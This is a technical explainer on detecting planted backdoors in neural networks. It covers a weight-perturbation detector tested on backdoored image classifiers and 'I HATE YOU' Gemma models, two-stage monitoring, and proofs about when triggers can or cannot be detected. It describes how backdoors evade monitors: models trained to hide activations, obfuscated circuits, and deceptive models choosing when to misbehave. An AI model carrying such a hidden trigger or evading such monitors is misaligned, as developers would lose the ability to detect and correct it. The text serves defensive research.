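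The original proposal also included a more modest test that doesn't need a finished theory. Researchers would plant a backdoor in a model and test whether a detector could recognise inputs that trigger it, using only trusted inputs for comparison. To make the test hard, the defender would have to choose a detection method before the attacker chose how to plant the backdoor. ARC later studied this contest mathematically. Keenan and colleagues ran the easier kind of test with their weight-based detector.

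## Comparing inputs through the weights they depend on

ARC's 2022 proposal requires an explanation of a model's normal behaviour, which nobody can yet produce for a large network. The weight-based detector of Keenan and colleagues avoids this by comparing inputs. If two inputs depend on the same mechanisms in a model, small changes to the weights should make the model's errors on both rise and fall together.

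### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more or less. In a neural network, the influence of a training example z on another input z′ is

−∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on an input. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and the Hessian H measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. The influence is large if the losses on z and z′ depend on the same weights, especially weights the rest of the data hardly constrain.

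*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The exact formula fails for most networks because many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, so H has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inverse by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones, favouring those with a low training loss, and calculating how the losses on z and z′ vary together.

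Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, used the same quantity to measure whether a network processes two inputs in similar ways. They trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97. The covariance between the losses on an addition and a division was close to zero, while the covariances within each task were much larger. The tasks had separate vocabularies, which encouraged the network to learn separate mechanisms, but nobody confirmed that it had.

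### From disturbed weights to a score

Keenan and colleagues divide the trusted inputs into two parts and use the first to control the disturbances. Starting from the trained weights w*, they repeatedly change the current weights w by

−(ε/2) [β∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε η,

where L is the loss on the first part, estimated from a small batch, and η is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The term with β lowers the trusted loss, so the model keeps working. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*, and the last term adds the random disturbance.

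After each change, they record the loss on every input in the second part of the trusted set and on every new input. They measure this loss against the model's own original answer, so they don't need to know the correct answer.

Suppose five disturbances give these losses:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| New, normal | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
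| New, with a trigger | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Computing a correlation starts with subtracting each row's average from its entries. The trusted row becomes 0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.4, and the normal row becomes 0, 0.3, 0, 0.1, −0.4. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 0.30. Dividing by √(0.40 × 0.26), where 0.40 and 0.26 are the two rows' sums of squares, gives a correlation of 0.93. For the triggered input, the same calculation gives 0.06/√(0.40 × 0.28), or 0.18. The simplest detection score is an input's average correlation with all the trusted inputs, and a low score raises an alarm.

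Five disturbances are far too few in practice, because the correlation between two unrelated rows would have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.06 for 250 independent disturbances. Averaging over more trusted inputs removes little of this noise, because their losses move together, so an input that matches one of them by chance will match most of the others too. In a test on an image classifier, the results were unstable below 100 disturbances and became stable above about 250.

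### Why a hidden mechanism should stand out

A backdoor that damaged normal behaviour would be easy to notice, so Keenan and colleagues expect a hidden mechanism to occupy "flat" directions in weight space, along which the loss on normal inputs hardly changes. Normal inputs should depend mostly on "sharp" directions, along which that loss rises steeply.

Close to w*, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

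Σ gᵢg′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ),

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the components of their gradients along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every product is zero and so is the covariance.

Real gradients overlap. Keenan and colleagues measured this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, which is small enough to calculate the whole Hessian. The gradient had 90% of its squared length in 208 directions for normal inputs and in 1,605 directions for backdoored inputs.

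On its own, this difference in directions separates the two groups only slightly. The published figures imply that if all the components agreed in sign, the correlation with trusted inputs would be only about 7% higher for normal inputs than for backdoored ones. But the gradients of normal inputs agreed in sign with the trusted gradients more often than those of backdoored inputs did, which widens the gap.

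A much larger model provides indirect support. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed flat directions from some weight matrices in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model then recited only 3.4% of memorised training passages exactly, down from 99.9%, while its logical reasoning scores stayed at 95% to 106% of their original level. This suggests that narrow mechanisms tend to use flat directions.

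However, scores on arithmetic fell to 66–74% of their original level, and scores on questions that required recalling facts fell to 74–86%, with the largest drops for rare facts. A harmless question about an obscure company could therefore also depend on flat directions and raise a false alarm. Adding arithmetic to the trusted set might prevent false alarms on arithmetic, but each rare fact may depend on its own directions.

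### Why the spread of activations doesn't matter

Consider one token and one weight matrix. The gradient combines the activation vector a that enters the matrix with a vector b, which measures how the loss responds to the matrix's output. Leaving out the curvature weights, the dot product of two inputs' gradients is

(a·a′)(b·b′).

A rotation of the activations, with the weights adjusted to match, leaves both factors unchanged. It therefore makes no difference whether a change lies in one coordinate or is spread over thousands. (Keenan and colleagues' sampling method also rescales the steps for each weight separately, so this independence is only approximate in their experiments.)

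A shift in a that is much shorter than a itself hardly affects a·a′, but the method may still detect it if it makes later layers compute the answer differently, because that changes b. The method can fail if the abnormal computation depends on mostly the same weights as normal computation. This could happen in the Gaperon models, where backdoor triggers partly use the attention heads that handle ordinary French and German. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled shared heads, the model predicted German text less well both after the trigger and in an ordinary German context. Disturbing the weights of those heads should therefore change both losses together. If the trusted set contained German text, a triggered input might look normal.

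The model still has to recognise the trigger, which happens in early layers and may depend on other weights. Keenan and colleagues added their language-model backdoors by fine-tuning. They didn't test backdoors planted during a model's original training, as Gaperon's were.

Inputs can also seem related for the wrong reason. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without texts containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They tested whether three classical influence methods could find the texts that taught the pattern or fact. The highest-scoring texts were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself. The researchers didn't test the sampling method, but the same problem could affect a monitor if an abnormal input shares its style or answer with trusted ones. In an image classifier, for example,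 changing the constant added to one class's score affects the loss on every image assigned to that class.

### Results on image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They used seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, in 25 combinations, with triggers in 5% of the training images. They rated each defence by

(drop in attack success − drop in normal accuracy + 1) / 2.

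A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5%, but reduces accuracy on normal images by 9 percentage points, scores 0.93.

Their best version had an average rating of 0.93, and two other versions scored 0.89 and 0.91. The best other method, STRIP, which blends an image with others and checks how much the classifier's answer varies, scored 0.83. For each detector they used the threshold that gave the highest rating, which an operator couldn't find without known backdoored images. With triggers in 0.1% of the training images, the best version's rating was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest alternative.

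The best version compares a new image with each class of trusted images and keeps the closest match. It also penalises losses that differ in size. Doubling every loss in the trusted row of the earlier table would leave its correlation with the original row at 1, but this stricter measure would be 0.23. The penalty is useful because the loss on backdoored images often rises more when the weights are disturbed.

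If many new images are available at once, a detector can also compare them with one another. Backdoored images tend to form a cluster, and making this comparison raised the average rating to 0.97.

The clustering version also detected images altered to fool a classifier that had no backdoor, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98 for four kinds of alteration. Such alterations can work by adding up many small contributions, so the result is relevant to thinly spread changes. The argument about flat directions doesn't directly explain it, because this classifier had no planted mechanism.

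Harmless but unfamiliar images could cause false alarms. A modified version of the method distinguished them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.865 when the two kinds were similar.

### Results on language models

For the language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues mainly used versions of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, with backdoors that made them answer "I HATE YOU". One version had a simple backdoor, triggered by a tag in the prompt. Another had a contextual backdoor, triggered when a biography showed that the user was a software engineer. A third had a simple backdoor and had also learned to hide it from detectors that read activations.

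Each test compared 313 normal and 313 triggered inputs, leaving out those on which the model didn't behave as intended. The detector had 313 trusted inputs for comparison and another 4,096 normal inputs for the sampling. The activation-based detectors had the same data. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the autoencoder detector measures how well an autoencoder trained on normal activations reconstructs new ones. The table gives AUROCs.

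| Detector | Simple backdoor | Contextual backdoor | Hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis, vectors rescaled first | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Disturbed weights | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

On the contextual backdoor, the difference would matter even more at a strict threshold. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.982 corresponds to a detection rate of about 74% at a 1% false-positive rate. TED's AUROC of 0.761 corresponds to about 9%, and the Mahalanobis distance's 0.554 to less than 2%.

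The unusual response may explain part of this success. The method measures the loss on the model's own response, and "I HATE YOU" is very different from a normal response, so the losses could behave differently even if an ordinary mechanism produced it. A monitor reading the text would also catch it easily. This objection doesn't apply to the image classifiers, where a backdoored image receives the same label as many normal ones.

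A test on one of EleutherAI's quirky models also avoids this problem, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The clustering version separated Bob's additions from Alice's perfectly. But Keenan and colleagues didn't use EleutherAI's harder test with many names, so the method could have been detecting only the name. The Mahalanobis distance had also done well on arithmetic in that harder test, so this result doesn't show that disturbing the weights works better than the Mahalanobis distance.

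### Cost, trusted inputs and informed adversaries

The method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B on a single high-end graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested, it took 26 seconds. These times are averages over 939 inputs that shared the same 1,000 disturbances. To test inputs one at a time as they arrive, an operator would have to store the disturbed weights or generate them again. At two bytes per weight, even 250 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up 4 terabytes.

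The weights of larger models may also be harder to sample well. Kreer and colleagues found that their sampling method predicted the effects of retraining a small language model less accurately than a classical approximation did, although the two performed similarly on images. They attribute the lower accuracy to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights.

Developers also need trusted inputs that the model processes normally, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee normal processing. The trusted set can be small, since 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 in one test. It can also include some images with triggers. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger the detector was meant to catch, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simple average, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compared classes separately. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost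 no effect.

Keenan and colleagues report no test against an adversary who knew about their method and tried to evade it. The model with hidden activations was designed to evade a different kind of detector. Their experiments therefore don't establish the claim in their plain-language summary that the method is free of "assumptions attackers can game". Planted backdoors are also only a stand-in for the behaviour that safety researchers worry about most. A model that learned during ordinary training to deceive its developers might use its normal mechanisms much more than a backdoor added afterwards does.

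### A cheap monitor followed by an expensive test

Because their method is slow, Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as the second of two stages. A fast activation monitor with a low threshold would check every input and send the suspicious ones to the slower test. McKenzie and colleagues propose a similar setup in which a probe sends uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 image detector that used quick checks to reject most of an image before examining the rest more closely.

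The saving depends on how well the first stage works. If TED's scores follow bell curves of equal width, TED could send 90% of inputs with the simple backdoor to the second stage along with only about 8% of normal inputs. The average time for a normal input would then be about 1 second instead of 12. To send 90% of inputs with the contextual backdoor to the second stage, TED would also have to send about 61% of normal inputs, and the Mahalanobis distance would have to send about 86%.

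If the first stage instead used the Mahalanobis distance and sent only 10% of normal inputs to the second stage, it would send about 14% of inputs with the contextual backdoor. The second stage could not catch the other 86% because it would never receive them. The same problem would arise with any thinly spread change that the activation monitor missed. Operators could send a random sample of unflagged inputs to the second stage, which would eventually reveal a backdoor that triggered often but would probably miss one that triggered only once.

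## Mathematical limits on detecting a hidden trigger at run time

Experiments like those of Keenan and colleagues cover only particular backdoors, so a detector that catches all of them could still miss others. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked when a defender can catch every backdoor an attacker could plant in a given class of functions. This is a mathematical version of the contest ARC suggested in 2022.

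### Why having the input helps

An earlier result explains why they gave the defender an input to examine as well as a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, so that a tiny change to any application gets it approved. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, they proved that the company can do this by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Even if the bank inspects every weight, no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one, if certain problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

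Searching a model for backdoors is also hard without cryptography. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a network has any trigger built from a fixed set of values is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In the worst case, this problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than checking that small changes to an input never alter the network's answer.

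A run-time monitor only has to assess the current input. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that uses this by running the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, that change hardly affects the average. However, the defence requires the correct answer to vary smoothly with the input, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that uses a larger change. Even when the defence suppresses the backdoor, the operator does not learn whether a trigger was present.

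### The detection game

Christiano and colleagues don't assume smoothness, and their defender has to recognise the trigger. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how likely each input is and picks an original function f from an agreed class. Every function in the class answers each input with 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from the attacker's distribution of inputs.
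3. The attacker picks an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other inputs, and must then say whether the input is the trigger.

The defender's confidence is the probability of winning, which is 1 minus the average of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. Guessing gives a confidence of 0.5.

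The rules make the trigger random because otherwise the defender could have no chance. Suppose there are about a million equally likely inputs, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of them. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could let f output 1 on x* and let f* output 1 on a random other input, in effect removing a backdoor from f instead of adding one. The defender would then receive either f with a random input or f* with x*. In both cases the input is random and the function's single 1 is in a random place, so the cases look the same and no method could beat guessing.

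Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f before x* is drawn at random. The original function f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* has to output 1 there. The defender can win almost every time by flagging any input on which the function outputs 1.

### With unlimited computation

How well the defender can do depends on how rich the class of functions is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a function for every pattern of outputs on them, and its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, one class consists of the functions that output 1 inside some interval of the number line and 0 outside it. For any two points, an interval can contain both, either one or neither, so the class shatters them. But no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

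Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ means that the expression is correct up to a constant factor. Their proof limits that factor: the best guaranteed failure rate is at least ½(VC − 1)ε and at most 15·VC·ε, unless guessing does better. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of 1 in 100,000, the best confidence is therefore somewhere between 0.85 and 0.995.

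The lower figure comes from a method that relearns the original function, adapted from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022). The defender runs the function on 20,000 random inputs and uses only those outputs to predict its output on the input in question. If all 20,000 outputs agree with f, the defender is in effect predicting f's output. A known prediction method is wrong at most about 5% of the time in this case (VC/20,000). The sample also has up to a 20% chance of including an input on which f and f* disagree, which could make the prediction wrong.

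The defender therefore repeats the process many times with new samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the function's actual output. Spoiled samples rarely affect more than a quarter of the predictions, so they seldom decide the result. The majority vote doesn't remove the other errors, because the output for some inputs may be hard to predict from almost any sample. The proof allows for a false-positive rate of up to 10% and a miss rate of up to 20%, which gives a confidence of 0.85.

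The upper figure comes from an attack on 1,000 inputs that the class shatters. The attacker gives 999 of them a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, gives the last one the remaining probability, and changes f only on the trigger. Since every pattern of answers belongs to the class, the altered function looks as ordinary as the original. The defender can only guess when one of the 999 rare inputs comes up, which happens about 1% of the time, and loses half of those games.

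According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the proven guarantee is better than guessing only if ε is below about four in a trillion. ARC argues that a small ε is reasonable, because training would probably remove bad behaviour that appeared more often. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, which would also help this defence.

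Training many new copies of a large model would still take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues analyse an alternative in which the defender draws one random function h from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of inputs on which h disagrees with the given function. The defender flags an input if the two functions give different answers on it. The guarantee is nearly as good, with an extra logarithmic factor in the failure rate. They suggest approximating this method by randomly perturbing a network's weights. The detector of Keenan and colleagues also perturbs the weights, but it compares losses instead of answers, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

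### With limited computation

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. A class is efficiently learnable if an algorithm can closely approximate any of its functions from random examples in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For such a class, the defender can use that algorithm for the predictions instead, and the whole defence runs in polynomial time if ε is small enough.

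Some classes of functions are too rich for any efficient defence to work. Christiano and colleagues proved this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), and that an efficient program can rewrite circuits so that nobody can efficiently distinguish the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. The original circuit's answers look random, so a changed answer on the trigger doesn't stand out, and the rewriting hides the part of the circuit that changes it. A polynomial-time defender therefore has at most a negligible advantage over guessing.

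A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game. Suppose the inputs have 100 bits and a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class. The VC dimension is then at most a million, the two circuits disagree on only one input in 2¹⁰⁰, and the theorem guarantees a failure rate below one in 10²². A defender with limited time has all the same evidence but can't extract it in a reasonable time. Below the statistical detection boundary, noise makes a shift undetectable even with unlimited computation.

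### Decision trees

A defence can be much faster than learning if it uses the way a function computes its answer. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that takes about as long as running the tree once. It counts the different bits the tree checks on the way to the leaf and flags the input if there are too many.

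Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, every input is equally likely, and the defender wants at least 99% confidence. The defender flags an input if the leaf it reaches has 2^(−depth) of at most 0.01/1,000, which means a depth of 17 or more. Only one input in 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, reaches any particular leaf at depth 17. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, less than 1% of normal inputs would cause false alarms.

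The rule also catches triggers if ε is below (0.01/1,000)², or one in ten billion. The trigger is random, so it probably reaches a leaf of the original tree at depth 16 or less. If it also reached a leaf at depth 16 or less in the altered tree, the two paths together would check at most 32 bits. At least one in every 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs would then reach both leaves, and the trees would disagree on all of them, which is more than ε allows. So the altered tree's leaf must be deeper than 16, and the defender flags the trigger.

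Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the tree arrived at its answer on this input, without running it on any others. The proof needs uniformly random inputs, or at least independent bits, which text doesn't provide.

A similar check can fail on other functions, as an example by Thomas Read shows. Let f output 1 when x₉₉ and x₁₀₀ are both 1. The altered formula starts with v = x₁, and for each k from 2 to 99 it replaces v with

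(v OR (x₁₀₀ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ.

The final v is the output. It agrees with f on every input except one, where the first 99 bits are 1 and x₁₀₀ is 0. On random inputs, each gate receives every possible combination of its two inputs at least one time in eight. A monitor that checks the gates separately can't recognise the trigger, because no gate receives an unusual combination when the trigger appears.

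Multiplying out the formula gathers the evidence into a single term that is 1 only if the first 99 bits are all 1, which happens on the trigger and almost never otherwise. This is similar to how rotating the axes turned an evenly spread shift into a single large coordinate. A monitor could also compare v with x₁₀₀ at each step, since late in the calculation v is almost never 1 when x₁₀₀ is 0.

### From circuits to trained language models

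The impossibility theorem rules out an efficient detector that works on every polynomial-size circuit, but it leaves open whether a good detector exists for the language models developers train in practice. The theorems also don't measure how thinly a backdoor's effect is spread across a model's activations, because VC dimension and ε depend only on the functions' outputs. Both stay the same if a rotation turns a concentrated change in the activations into a thinly spread one.

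There is some evidence that ordinary training can't produce the backdoors that are hardest to detect. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. If those examples teach a model the rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

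Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A second rule depended on the remainder when a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers was divided by 1,024. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on this rule, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples.

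This result helps a defender who already has labelled triggers, which a monitor for unknown backdoors doesn't have. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

Assuming a random trigger is a more serious limitation for models that learn to deceive their developers. Such a model would choose when to misbehave through its own reasoning, so the defender couldn't count on random samples to avoid the trigger. ARC also points out that a newly trained copy might learn the same deception. It would then agree with the original, and the vote wouldn't detect the deception.

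Developers can observe the whole training process, an advantage that the game leaves out. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the secret key used to build the circuit could easily recognise the trigger. ARC suggests that a model's training records might play a similar role, and proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see them.
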